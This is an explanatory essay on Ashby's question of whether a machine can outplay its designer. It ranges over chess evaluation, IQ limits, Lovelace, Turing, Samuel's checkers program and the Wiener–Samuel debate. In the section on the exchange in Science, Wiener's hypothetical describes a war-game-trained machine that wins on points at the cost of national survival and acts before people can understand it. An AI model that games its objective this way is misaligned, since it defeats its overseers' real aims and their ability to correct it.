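# Is human intelligence a hard ceiling on the judgment we can build into machines?

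## What was Ashby asking, and what was his hypothesis?

William Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He spent about thirty years in psychiatric posts, according to the Science Museum Group's *Ashby, William Ross 1903*, the last twelve of them at Barnwood House, a private hospital in Gloucester. Alongside this work, he developed his theories in a private journal that he began in 1928. It runs to about 7,400 pages, according to ashby.info (2008), the website that publishes it. He became briefly famous for the Homeostat, a machine that he and a laboratory assistant finished in March 1948, using four surplus bomb-control units from the Royal Air Force. It had four needles, and when something pushed them off centre, it kept changing its own internal settings until they came back.

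Ashby's daughter Jill recounts in *Biography* that the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch wrote to Ashby in January 1952 to invite him to New York. McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences, ten meetings between 1946 and 1953 at which mathematicians, engineers, physiologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists argued about feedback, brains and computing machines. Ashby attended only the ninth, on 20 and 21 March 1952. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* lists two papers from him, one on the Homeostat and one on chess-playing machines. Several of the more technical regulars pressed him to explain in what sense the Homeostat learned anything.

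Ashby had been working toward the chess paper for some time. His index to his journal, reproduced on ashby.info's *Chess* page, has entries from 1951 on how to play "super chess" and on chess and the "information amplifier". In one summary from that year, he warns that eliminating wrong moves "may eliminate too much". A companion article, *Can a Mechanical Chess-player Outplay its Designer?*, appeared in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1952, according to the bibliography at ashby.info.

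### Outplaying and beating

Ashby deliberately asked whether a machine could "outplay" its designer, not just whether it could beat him by winning the game. By 1952, the idea that a machine could win was no longer very daring. Shannon (1950), the founder of information theory, had already told readers of *Scientific American* in *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". It could do this just by working through more moves than he can, faster and without getting tired.

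Ashby wanted to exclude victories that came from looking further ahead, so he limited the machine to looking as far ahead as its designer could. If the designer can follow a line of play for three moves, the machine can also look three moves ahead, and to outplay him it must have better criteria for judging the positions it reaches.

Without the handicap, the question is too easy. A machine programmed with its designer's opinions about chess and running a thousand times faster than he thinks would probably beat him, even though it contained no opinion that he lacked. The American Society for Cybernetics says the talk was about what chess automata would need to defeat human opponents, which doesn't distinguish winning through speed from winning through opinions the designer lacks.

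Roger Conant, who reprinted the companion article in 1981, thought the question applied well beyond chess. In his introduction to *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) and the chess article, he connected it with the Argument from Design, an old argument for the existence of God. That argument takes it as self-evident that nothing can show more design than its designer put into it, so a machine that played chess better than its designer would be a counterexample.

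### Analysis and judgment

Ashby used the word "analysis" for working out, move by move, what follows from a particular position: if I go there, he goes there, and then I take the knight. Programmers now call this search. The trouble is that the possibilities multiply very quickly. Ashby imagined a board with ten pieces a side, each able to move to about six squares. He estimated that a machine checking a million possibilities a second would need nearly a billion billion years to examine two moves by each player.

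That figure is far too large for chess. Ashby multiplied as though all ten men moved at every turn, but a player moves only one. Each turn therefore offers about 60 choices, and two moves by each side make 60⁴ sequences, or roughly 13 million, which his machine could get through in thirteen seconds. His conclusion still holds, because every further turn multiplies the total by 60. Five moves by each side make 60¹⁰ sequences, which would take the same machine some 19,000 years.

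So search nearly always has to stop in the middle of the game, and the player then needs a way to tell a good position from a bad one. Judgment means rating a position without working out all its consequences. In *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, the computer scientist Hsu (2025) uses the standard modern term "evaluation function" for a rule *f* that takes a position *p* and returns a number *f(p)* rating how good it is.

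*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) gives a well-known early example. Its formula counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, and subtracts the opponent's total from the player's own. It also subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth for each available move. The king counts as 200, so that no other gain can make up for losing it.

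The machine looks ahead to a fixed depth, scores the positions it reaches, and assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the machine. If one move allows replies that score +3 and −5, and another allows replies that score +1 and 0, the machine chooses the second move because its worst outcome is 0 rather than −5. Looking ahead is analysis, but the queen's value of 9 is a judgment that the machine got from Shannon.

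Ashby took his own illustration from José Raúl Capablanca, world chess champion from 1921 to 1927. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it stays on squares of one colour. Capablanca advised players facing a bishop to keep their pawns on squares of that colour. Properly supported pawns there block the bishop, which is less valuable when it has few squares to move to. The advice can seem odd at first because those are the only squares where the bishop can capture pawns.

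A player who follows the rule puts his pawn on a dark square because the enemy bishop moves on dark squares. He doesn't work out what the bishop will do over the next fifteen moves, but trusts that this placement usually turns out well. Capablanca added that the needs of a particular position sometimes override the rule.

Strong players can be wrong about rules of this kind for a long time. Capablanca noted that some of the best masters of an earlier generation had preferred knights to bishops, and that hardly any master of his own day would have agreed with them. An expert who had built a chess machine in the 1890s might well have written that preference into it, and the machine would then have played with the error no matter how many moves ahead it calculated.

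### The basic hypothesis

Ashby's basic hypothesis, as he called it, was that human intelligence goes so far and then stops. He still held this view four years later, writing that "man's intellectual powers are as bounded as are those of his muscles". The hypothesis implies that there are rules of judgment for the chess machine that are better than any its designer can write down. The designer cannot overcome this limit by trying harder, because he would still be using the same intelligence.

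Under the hypothesis, a designer would not solve the problem by writing out all his best rules and letting the machine choose among them, because the machine could do no better than the best rule the designer wrote.

Ashby compared the designer to a weak chess player who wants his son to be world champion. If the father teaches him everything he knows, the son will play about as well as his father. To become champion, the son must get most of his skill from somewhere other than his father's lessons.

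The argument about the list is sound, but it proves slightly less than it seems to. It limits the machine to the best rule on the list, which may be better than the designer's ordinary play. A designer may include an excellent rule without knowing that it is his best, and a machine that discovered this by trial could already play better than he does. The limit is looser still if the machine may combine the rules. An evaluation formula with ten terms, each with ten possible weights, has ten billion versions. The designer supplied every term, but he has not examined the formulas and does not know which plays best. Whether a machine that settles on one of them has gone beyond its designer, or only made good use of what he gave it, depends on what we count as his contribution.

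Today the usual procedure for choosing is training by feedback. The machine plays, receives a signal about how well it did, and changes its internal numbers to make whatever went well more likely next time. If it tends to lose games in which it gave up a rook for a bishop, the weight on the rook goes up. Shannon thought the chief weakness of the chess machine he described was that it would not learn from its mistakes in this way.

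The signal can be an outcome signal, which comes from the world or the rules of the game, as when the machine wins or loses. It can also be human grading, in which a person looks at two of the machine's moves and says which is better. The difference matters because human grading brings back the limits of human judgment.

### Three things a ceiling can mean

Talk of a ceiling on machine judgment runs together three limits that can sit at quite different heights.

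One limit is that designers can program only what they can state as explicit rules. Ashby's hypothesis directly concerns this limit, which may well lie below the designer's own ability, since a strong player often cannot say why a move looks right to him and so cannot program that judgment. The father in Ashby's comparison faces the same limit whenever he gives a lesson.

Makers also face a limit on what they can find by any means, including building a machine, running it and seeing what it produces. The father who has nothing left to teach his son can still enter him in tournaments. Ashby thought this limit was different from the limit on what makers can write down. If human intelligence restricted both equally, the answer to his question would quickly be no, because any method for getting past the designer would itself have to come from a designer.

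The remaining limit is on what makers can recognize as better when they see it. In chess this limit seems loose, because the father can read the tournament table without understanding any of his son's moves. But he can't look at one move before the game is over and say whether it was good. He recognizes better play by its results, and someone who had to recognize it by inspecting the moves would be much worse off.

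Ashby gave an example from outside chess. People might want a form of social organization that stays stable with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten crimes of violence a week and a minimum family income of £500 a year. Nobody can write down such an organization, but a machine might find one by rejecting arrangements until the conditions hold. People could recognize success without understanding how the arrangement works, because they could check each condition by counting.

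The example also shows how narrow this sort of recognition can be. An arrangement could meet all three figures and still be dreadful in some respect that nobody thought to list. A list of social aims is only as good as the people who wrote it, whereas the rules of chess define winning completely.

To compare what the people do in such a case with what the machine does, Ashby measured selection in bits. Selecting means keeping some candidates and rejecting the others. Choosing one of two equally likely alternatives takes one bit, choosing one of four takes two bits, and choosing one of *N* takes log₂ *N* bits.

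He explained it with a telephone call. A man knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green, which is a selection of one bit. His secretary then looks up Green's number in a directory of 50,000, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. Both selected the same plumber, but she selected from a much larger set. People who name three conditions for a society are like the man, and a machine that searches through possible societies is like the secretary.

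The unit measures the amount of selection but not its quality. The secretary's 15.6 bits do not make her a better judge of plumbers than her employer. If Green is the wrong man for the job, she will find his number just as reliably. Showing that a machine selects from a larger set than its designer did therefore does not yet show that it judges better, and outplaying the designer depends on better judgment.

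Ashby suggested drawing new rules from a random source and letting feedback from results sort them. The physicist Donald MacKay had proposed something similar to the Macy group at its eighth conference, in 1951, saying that automata might reason inductively with the help of random strategies. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, the statistician Leonard Savage replied that randomness adds nothing and can only make problem solving less efficient. Savage was absent in 1952, but the engineer Julian Bigelow attended and objected that chance brings no information and that analysis and strategy are the same thing.

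## Does human intelligence in fact run out?

Ashby's evidence that human intelligence has a limit was a graph of the IQ scores that the psychologist David Wechsler found among normal adults. It appears in Ashby's 1956 paper on the intelligence amplifier, which Conant reprinted in the chapter *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*. The curve peaks around 100, but Ashby extended the axis to 400 so that readers would notice how much of the right-hand side is blank. He wrote that few people score above 150 and nobody scores above 200. He saw little point in looking for another Napoleon or Archimedes to manage a civilization that had grown too complicated for its people.

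He compared this with the Romans, who may well have thought of breeding stronger slaves when a job needed more strength. The steam engine solved that problem. A modern workman has a thousand horsepower at hand, while his own muscles supply about a tenth of one. An amplifier that multiplied intelligence by the same factor of ten thousand would give its user an IQ of a million.

### What an IQ curve can show

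An IQ score ranks a person against other people rather than measuring a quantity of intelligence. Testers give the same questions to a large sample of people, then set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, at 15. If scores follow the bell curve, 150 is 3.3 standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 2,300 reaches it. A score of 200 is 6.7 standard deviations above the average, and about one person in 76 billion would reach it, but far fewer than 76 billion people are alive.

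So the right-hand side of Ashby's graph would be blank whatever people's abilities were. If everyone became twice as good at reasoning, the testers would set the new average at 100 and there would still be nobody above 200. Strength is different because a hundred kilograms weighs the same whoever lifts it, so weightlifting records may be evidence of the limits of muscle. An IQ of a million would be 66,660 standard deviations above the average, which doesn't describe any particular ability.

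The computer scientist Toby Walsh notes in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that without this rescaling, test scores have risen over the past century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. A century is too short for brains to have evolved much, so whatever the tests measure had some room to rise. Walsh uses the effect to show how slowly intelligence improves, which is also a fair reading.

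In an aphorism from his card index, reproduced by the Cybernetics Society, Ashby wrote that an IQ test "measures only the degree to which Subject and Composer think alike". If he was right, the tests also have a ceiling, because the test-writer decides which answers are correct, and anyone who finds a better answer could lose marks for it.

### One mind or many

An IQ test also measures one person working alone, and most difficult work isn't done alone. Ashby had thought about how people might work together before he gave his chess paper. Next to his 1951 notes on super-chess, the index on ashby.info lists an advanced society "planned as a super brain", which should be able to play it. A 1952 entry is about how to organize a chess-playing society. The W. Ross Ashby Digital Archive's *Other Index 2*, which lists his notes on society, includes the idea that a man in society is like a neurone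 in the brain, so the same solution will do for both. In another entry, he writes that the human brain may not be an optimal component.

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the neural-network library Keras, gave society a much larger part in his November 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, a machine slightly cleverer than people would design a cleverer machine, which would design a still cleverer one, and so on until people were far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered nine days later in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, which quotes Chollet's essay almost passage by passage.

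Chollet argued that a brain does little on its own. A clever person who grew up in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape", and people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world or solve all its outstanding problems. In his view, most of our intelligence lies outside our heads, in books, computers, mathematics and science. He thought that no individual would design a mind better than his own, but that civilization as a whole might eventually produce one. He argued that this superhuman machine could not develop another greater than itself, any more than one of us could.

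Yudkowsky replied that the differences between people are very weak evidence of how much minds can differ. His reason, which also applies to Ashby's graph, comes from genetics. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. All ten would come together in only one person in 1,024, too rarely for natural selection to favour them much. Complicated mental machinery therefore has to be present in nearly everyone. Einstein had an unusually good copy of the ordinary human brain, so a graph of human scores covers only small variations on one design. Yudkowsky said we could use the same method to conclude that no human can walk on the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees build no rockets.

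He also said that a single system can get further than civilization has. People had built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, through recorded games and teaching. AlphaGo Zero started with no human games to learn from, and after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human player.

Groups of people don't always combine their intelligence very well either. Yudkowsky mentions the game in which Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player in the world, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. Those players were about as close as anyone has come to Ashby's chess-playing society.

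AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a machine can go beyond what civilization knows about a subject, but weaker evidence that one could do the same in designing minds. Every game of Go ends with a winner, so the program could learn from millions of games which of its habits worked. To find out whether a new mind is better than the last one, someone has to build it and test it on many kinds of work. Yudkowsky wrote that he saw no sharp distinction between the two problems. He may be right, but three days of Go training don't establish that. AlphaGo Zero also depended on civilization, because its makers had the computers, mathematics and published research that Chollet was talking about.

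Both men accept that a machine might surpass any individual, so we can answer Ashby's question without deciding which of them is right. They disagree about whether such a machine could then keep improving machines without the rest of civilization. Their exchange does affect what we mean by "the designer", because a research group with a library can write better rules than any one of its members and is therefore harder for a machine to outplay.

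How far machines could surpass us also depends on how much better than ours judgment can be. In 2016 Walsh expected machines to pass human intelligence within thirty or forty years, but he doubted they would then quickly pull far ahead. Physical laws limit every thinking machine, and intelligence may have further limits from its own complexity. He saw no reason to think people are close to such a limit, and little reason to think it is far above them.

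A machine might improve forever and still not get much smarter. If its intelligence starts at 1 and grows by a half, then a quarter, then an eighth, and so on, it improves at every step but never gets past 2. Walsh offers no measurement showing whether intelligence behaves this way. The MIRI reply to arguments from limits is that a limit can still be very high, just as a supernova's heat is finite but far more than a fireproof suit can withstand.

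### Ideas that a mind cannot have

The limit discussed so far is how much intelligence people have. The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), argued for a different kind of limit. He wrote that a type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that property or understand that theory. A monkey can grasp some things that a rat can't, and people can grasp some things that a monkey can't, such as what an electron is. McGinn saw no reason to assume that people can grasp everything.

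His main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains it, and considers two ways we might find that property. We could look inward, but introspection shows us a pain and not how it depends on nerve cells. We could study the brain, but our senses show us things laid out in space, and he thinks no arrangement of things in space could make the connection intelligible. Theory doesn't help either, because we bring in new concepts only to explain what we have observed, and observations of the brain never include the experience itself.

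The last step of McGinn's argument looks the weakest. A researcher can compare a brain scan with what the patient says he feels and look for a theory that fits both. McGinn would answer that any concept drawn from this comparison would still come from perception or introspection, but that answer assumes those two sources are as restrictive as he thinks, which is the point in dispute. He concedes that the long failure to solve the problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

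On McGinn's account, more intelligence of the usual sort would not help. Our descendants could have much larger frontal lobes and still not solve the problem if they formed concepts the way we do. In *Too hard for our kind of mind*, his review of McGinn in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor considered the possibility that we are "smart in the wrong way". A different sort of mind might find the problem easy, just as people find arithmetic easy and armadillos can't do it at all.

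None of this seems to apply to chess. Capablanca's advice about pawns and bishops uses concepts that every player has, and a player who had never thought of it could follow it at once. Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, we would need a separate argument to show that some rule for judging chess positions is beyond our understanding.

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, thinks people are "universal explainers" who can in principle understand anything that can be understood. Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a certain basic set of operations can imitate any other. He concludes that a human brain can think whatever an artificial mind can, given enough time and memory, and that technology can supply more of both.

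In *David Deutsch*, an interview for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pressed Deutsch on the differences between actual people. Patel cited a literacy survey that placed 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in the lowest group, who could not, for instance, total a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could have worked out the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem affecting so many people must lie in what they had learned and wanted to learn, not in their brains. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work.

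Patel then brought up identical twins who grow up in different families and still have very similar IQs, with a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that some unmeasured feature of the twins might affect how their parents treat them. One could defend almost any theory this way. Deutsch may not need this explanation, since people could inherit large differences in speed and memory and still all be able to reach the same ideas eventually.

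His critics object to the word "eventually." *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* (2025) argues that he confuses what a mind could do in theory with how well it performs. Two computers may both be universal in the technical sense, yet one may be useless for a job that the other finishes in a second. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a truly universal machine needs unlimited memory, which no person has. If a theory is too large for us to hold in our heads, then memory limits what we can think about.

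The post also denies that being able to run any program amounts to understanding. A clerk with a pencil could carry out every step of a chess program and play its excellent moves without learning why they were good. Deutsch can reply that a person with enough added memory and speed would understand the program too. He may be right, but a designer who has to write his rules this year is limited to the brain and equipment he has now.

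Deutsch's view is compatible with a machine outplaying its designer. He says that chess programs improved because programmers confined them, or made them confine themselves, ever more closely to promising lines of play, and he denies that such programs think. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments*, a similar essay, extends the denial to language models, arguing that making them larger improves their recognition of patterns but does not turn them into explainers. A machine that is not an explainer could still judge a chess position better than the person who built it.

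### Finding an idea and understanding it

McGinn and Deutsch mostly argue about what people could understand, while Ashby's designer has trouble finding something. Many people can follow a proof of Pythagoras's theorem, but very few would have discovered it. Finding an idea depends on how long somebody looks, where he happens to start and what other people have already tried. If he can't understand the idea, even a full explanation won't help him.

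The MIRI reply has a good example, although Yudkowsky uses it for another purpose. Someone in 1517 who saw the design of an air conditioner wouldn't realize that it would cool a house, because he wouldn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. If he stood in the room while the machine was running, he would notice that it worked. With some physics lessons, he could presumably follow the design too. He didn't come up with the air conditioner and couldn't recognize it from the design, but he was capable of understanding it.

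Michael Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory from feeling that it makes sense, though we commonly call both understanding. Physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe the behaviour of particles accurately, even if nobody can really picture a particle in two places at once. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to us, which would not prevent scientists from discovering it. Their criticism seems right about McGinn's appeals to bafflement. It is less fair to his argument about how we form concepts, which concerns whether we could arrive at the theory at all.

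People very often fail to find things, and a single later discovery is enough to prove that they did. It is much harder to show that people are unable to understand something, because a person who has not understood it yet may only need a better teacher. Chess grandmasters have learned ideas from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself the game, so human players were able to understand at least some of what they had missed.

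### How much of the premise the argument needs

Ashby's argument about chess can manage with much less than his basic hypothesis. Let *D* be the set of rules that the designer can write down today, *R* the set of all rules that the machine could use, and *V(r)* the strength of the machine's play with rule *r* when it looks no further ahead than the designer. The argument needs only this:

max *V(r)* over *D* < max *V(r)* over *R*

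The weaker premise is that the best rule the designer can write today is not the best there is. Deutsch could accept this without changing his view, because it allows *D* to go on growing for ever. Human progress even supports this premise, though it looks at first like evidence against Ashby. When Capablanca's generation stopped preferring knights to bishops, they showed that earlier masters had been judging by an inferior rule. Every later improvement in how people play has shown the same about the rule it replaced.

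The condition fails in some games. An adult can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly and write down how, so no machine will ever judge the game better than he does. Walsh's doubt matters here too, since a machine would have little to gain at chess if perfect judgment were only slightly better than a master's. But the size of that gap depends on chess, so no general theory of the human mind will tell us what it is.

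Ashby would need his full hypothesis only to show that people could never find some rules without a machine. If Deutsch is right, a designer with unlimited time and memory would find the same rules himself, and the machine would only find them sooner. That gain in speed might have been enough for Ashby, because he wanted his amplifier for social and economic problems and thought solving them was "a matter of some urgency".

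## Can a machine do only what its makers know how to order?

Suppose Ashby was right that there are better rules for judging chess positions than any the designer can write down. According to a much older argument, those rules would not help his machine, because a machine does only what somebody has told it to do. If nobody can write the better rules, nobody can tell the machine to follow them.

People usually trace this argument to the English mathematician Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published a translation of an article about the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed, and added her own notes. She began the last note by warning readers against "exaggerated ideas" of the engine's powers. She wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" but can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". In her view,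 it could follow mathematical analysis, by which she meant algebra and calculus, but could not anticipate any mathematical truth. It could only make available what we already know.

Mark Halpern defends her position in The American Scholar. He takes the remark to mean that a computer can carry out *only* the procedures people can specify, and that it can carry out *all* of them. The second claim explains why computers keep doing impressive things without thinking. Each new feat shows that people have found another algorithm, a procedure of simple steps that a person could in principle carry out by hand. The machine adds speed. Halpern thinks that crediting it with the intelligence in its output is like supposing there is an orchestra inside a CD player.

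His account fits a machine that beats its designer by checking more moves, since the designer could have found the same moves with enough time. Ashby excluded this kind of victory.

Lovelace herself thought that people could order the engine to find answers they didn't know. In an earlier note, she wrote that it could solve a formula nobody had ever worked out, as long as somebody knew the series of operations. Her example was the Moon's motion. Astronomers had separately calculated about 295 numbers describing its irregularities, but they agreed exactly on only 101 of them and disagreed about whether fourteen were positive or negative.

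Her famous program for the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that turns up in many formulas, shows the same gap between orders and answers. It finds each number from the earlier ones by solving

0 = A₀ + A₁B₁ + A₃B₃ + … + B₂ₙ₋₁

where the A's depend only on *n*. The first number, B₁, is 1/6. For the second, *n* is 2, A₀ is −3/10 and A₁ is 2, so B₃ = 3/10 − 2 × 1/6 = −1/30. Carrying on gives 1/42, −1/30, 5/66 and then −691/2730. Anyone who can handle fractions can follow the rule, but it is hard to imagine anyone looking at it and expecting a 691.

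### Turing's replies

Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of universal computers in the 1930s, named Lovelace's objection and offered several answers in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the machines of Lovelace's time gave her no reason to expect more. The Analytical Engine was universal, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer. If any digital computer can originate something, the Engine could have too, but this argument doesn't show that any can.

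One version of the objection is that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing asked who could be sure that their own original work had not grown from a seed planted by a teacher, or come from following well-known general principles. His question supports Ashby, because pupils sometimes surpass their teachers, so starting from what a teacher supplied does not by itself hold anyone to the teacher's level.

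Turing preferred the version of this objection that says a machine can never take us by surprise, and he answered that machines surprised him "with great frequency". Most of the surprises were mundane. He would hurriedly assume that the voltage was the same in two places, forget that he had assumed it, and then get a result he didn't expect. He knew that a critic would credit the surprise to his own mind and not to the machine. He replied that being surprised takes just as much of a "creative mental act" whether the cause is a person, a book or a machine.

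A wrong guess about a voltage doesn't prove much. Turing's better point was that people find the objection convincing because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. If that were true, working out consequences would be worthless, and a machine that did nothing else could never tell us anything new.

Elsewhere in the paper, Turing describes a small program he wrote for the Manchester computer that, given one sixteen-figure number, replied with another within two seconds. He defies anyone to predict the next reply from studying the earlier ones. Turing could presumably have worked out any reply by hand, but until he did, he would not have known it either.

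The legal philosopher Sylvie Delacroix objects that Turing changed the subject by talking about surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned. Lovelace wrote about originating things, and a rainbow can surprise us without originating anything. A friend can also come up with an original theorem that doesn't surprise us. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said he would be inclined to credit a machine with originating something if it did something interesting that we hadn't anticipated. But a mother often can't anticipate what her toddler will do next, and she doesn't necessarily call it original. Delacroix thinks that originating something requires trying to interpret other people's expectations and to challenge those expectations in a way people can still understand.

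Lovelace is probably right about the word "originate", but Ashby's machine does not have to originate anything in her sense. Its rule for judging bishops in chess can be better than the designer's even if the machine did not try to challenge anyone's expectations and the designer was not surprised.

Turing's last reply was a proposal to write a simple "child machine" and educate it, which he thought would be quicker than programming an adult mind directly. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that sixty people working at that rate for fifty years might produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation. One way to educate the child machine was to build it so that punishment made it less likely to repeat what it had just done and reward made it more likely to. He had tried this with one machine and taught it a few things, though he didn't consider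 the experiment really successful.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. A teacher doesn't need one, just as a schoolmaster doesn't need to know about his pupils' nerve cells. Turing thought this made it strange to say that a machine can do only what we know how to order.

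### The Lovelace test

In *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001), Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci tried to turn Lovelace's remark into a test that a machine could pass or fail. They were dissatisfied with Turing's test, in which a machine must pass for a person in a typed conversation, because it had encouraged programmers to build tricks to fool the judges. A machine passes their test if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. Vice lists three further conditions: nobody engineered the machine to produce that particular output, the output isn't a hardware fluke, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.

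The computer scientist Mark Riedl, who proposed a revised version of the test, complained that the original sets no clear or measurable parameters, according to R&D World. The problem seems to be the words "account for". An engineer can nearly always list the steps that led to a program's output, and if that counts as accounting for it, almost no program could pass. But the engineer may not know why those steps led to something good. If the test requires that explanation as well, many programs could pass, including some that are merely disorganized.

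Neither reading shows whether the machine judges better than its designer. A badly written program that plays terrible chess for reasons nobody can work out could satisfy the second reading. A machine that found an excellent rule its designer hadn't known would no longer satisfy it once he understood why the rule worked. Ashby was asking what the designer could have written beforehand, which this test doesn't measure because it depends on what he can explain afterwards.

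### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of playing time, to play better checkers than the person who wrote it. He gave the program the rules, a sense of direction towards a win, and a list of features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or whether it was an advantage or a disadvantage.

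Like Shannon's chess formula, the program's formula adds up measures of a position, each multiplied by a weight:

score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Each *t* compares the two sides on some feature, such as how freely their pieces can move. Samuel wrote 38 of these terms besides the piece advantage. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

The program adjusted the weights by comparing two of its own ratings. Suppose the formula rates a position at +4. After the next pair of moves, a search several moves ahead gives a rating of +10. The later rating is usually more reliable because it comes from positions further on in the game. The first rating was therefore probably too low, and the terms that counted in the position's favour should have had more weight.

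The program based each term's weight on a running record of how well the sign of the term's contribution correlated with the sign of these differences. It gave the largest weight to the term with the highest correlation and scaled the others to it by powers of two. If one term's correlation was between three and four times another's, its weight became eight (2³) times as large. When a correlation turned negative, the program reversed the term's sign, so that something it had treated as an advantage now counted against a position.

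The program also replaced terms that weren't helping. After every move it gave a mark to the term with the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks went to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. On average, the program replaced a term every eight moves, so it tried a discarded term again after 176 moves.

Much of the learning took place in self-play, in which a program plays against a copy of itself. Samuel called the two players Alpha and Beta. Only Alpha changed its formula during the game, and when Alpha won, Beta took over that formula. The program treated three losses by Alpha as a sign that its formula was changing in the wrong direction, and set the formula's leading weight to zero to force a large change.

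In the first series of 28 games, Alpha started with sixteen arbitrarily chosen terms, all weighted equally, and at first it played extremely badly. At least twenty different terms held the top position at some point, and two of them returned to it with their signs reversed. By games 15 to 21, some fairly good amateurs found the program "tricky but beatable", and by the end people described it as a better-than-average player. Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. Samuel then made the learning steadier, partly by introducing new terms only a quarter as often, and in the next 28 games Alpha won 18, lost four and drew six.

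Samuel's claim to have been outplayed doesn't quite meet Ashby's conditions. His program looked at least three moves ahead and sometimes as many as twenty, counting each side's moves separately, and it did not tire or overlook captures, so it could have beaten him through search alone. The games between Alpha and Beta are better evidence about judgment because both players searched in the same way, so the improvement must have come largely from the weights. These games show that the program's judgment improved. To find out whether it judged better than he did, Samuel would have had to choose a set of weights himself and play them against the learned ones at equal depth.

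The program was not a great player either. Samuel later reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that an improved version still could not outplay checkers masters. Beating one's programmer is a modest achievement if the programmer is an ordinary player, but Ashby's question required no more than that.

### The exchange in *Science*

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, rejected the idea that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can and do "transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He wrote that a checkers program became markedly better than its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He admitted that the list of factors it weighed might be rigid, but he still saw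 originality in its tactics and even in the weights it gave those factors.

Wiener was mostly worried about control. He granted that we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But a machine can finish its work long before anybody understands what it is doing, and criticising it afterwards is no use. He imagined a machine that learned to direct a nuclear war by playing war games. If the rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival.

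Samuel answered in September. In the central passage, which Today in Science History reproduces in *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine is not a genie and that, unless it malfunctions, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He says any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion.

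Yet both men say that a person supplied the list of features and the method of learning, and that the machine arrived at the weights by playing. Samuel's paper describes the correct weights as "unknown and unspecified" when learning began. A year later he could say that nothing came out that had not gone in, but only because he counted the weights as something he had put in, since they followed from his rules. Wiener counted only what the programmer had known or decided.

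Samuel and Wiener never settled their disagreement. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) still considered Wiener's fears largely unjustified. He pointed out that Wiener had been much calmer in 1952, when he expected machines to threaten us only by embodying "our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel told Wiener something close to this in 1960. Between those years, Samuel had finished his first learning program and demonstrated it on television in February 1956.

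### Ordering a procedure and knowing the result

A person can know how to order a procedure without knowing what it will produce. Samuel knew exactly how his program would change a weight, but he had to run it to find out what the weight would be. Turing dealt with a similar puzzle in 1950, when he asked how the rules of a learning machine could change if they already described everything it would do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed and the machine changes only other rules, "of a rather less pretentious kind". He compared the fixed rules to the Constitution of the United States, which stays much the same while Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws under it.

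If we accept Samuel's broad sense of "put in", the doctrine is true but sets no useful ceiling. Checkers is a finite game, so its rules determine whether each position is a win, a loss or a draw with perfect play. A programmer who types in the rules has therefore "put in" perfect play, even though he may be a weak player himself, and the doctrine would still be true of a machine that played perfectly.

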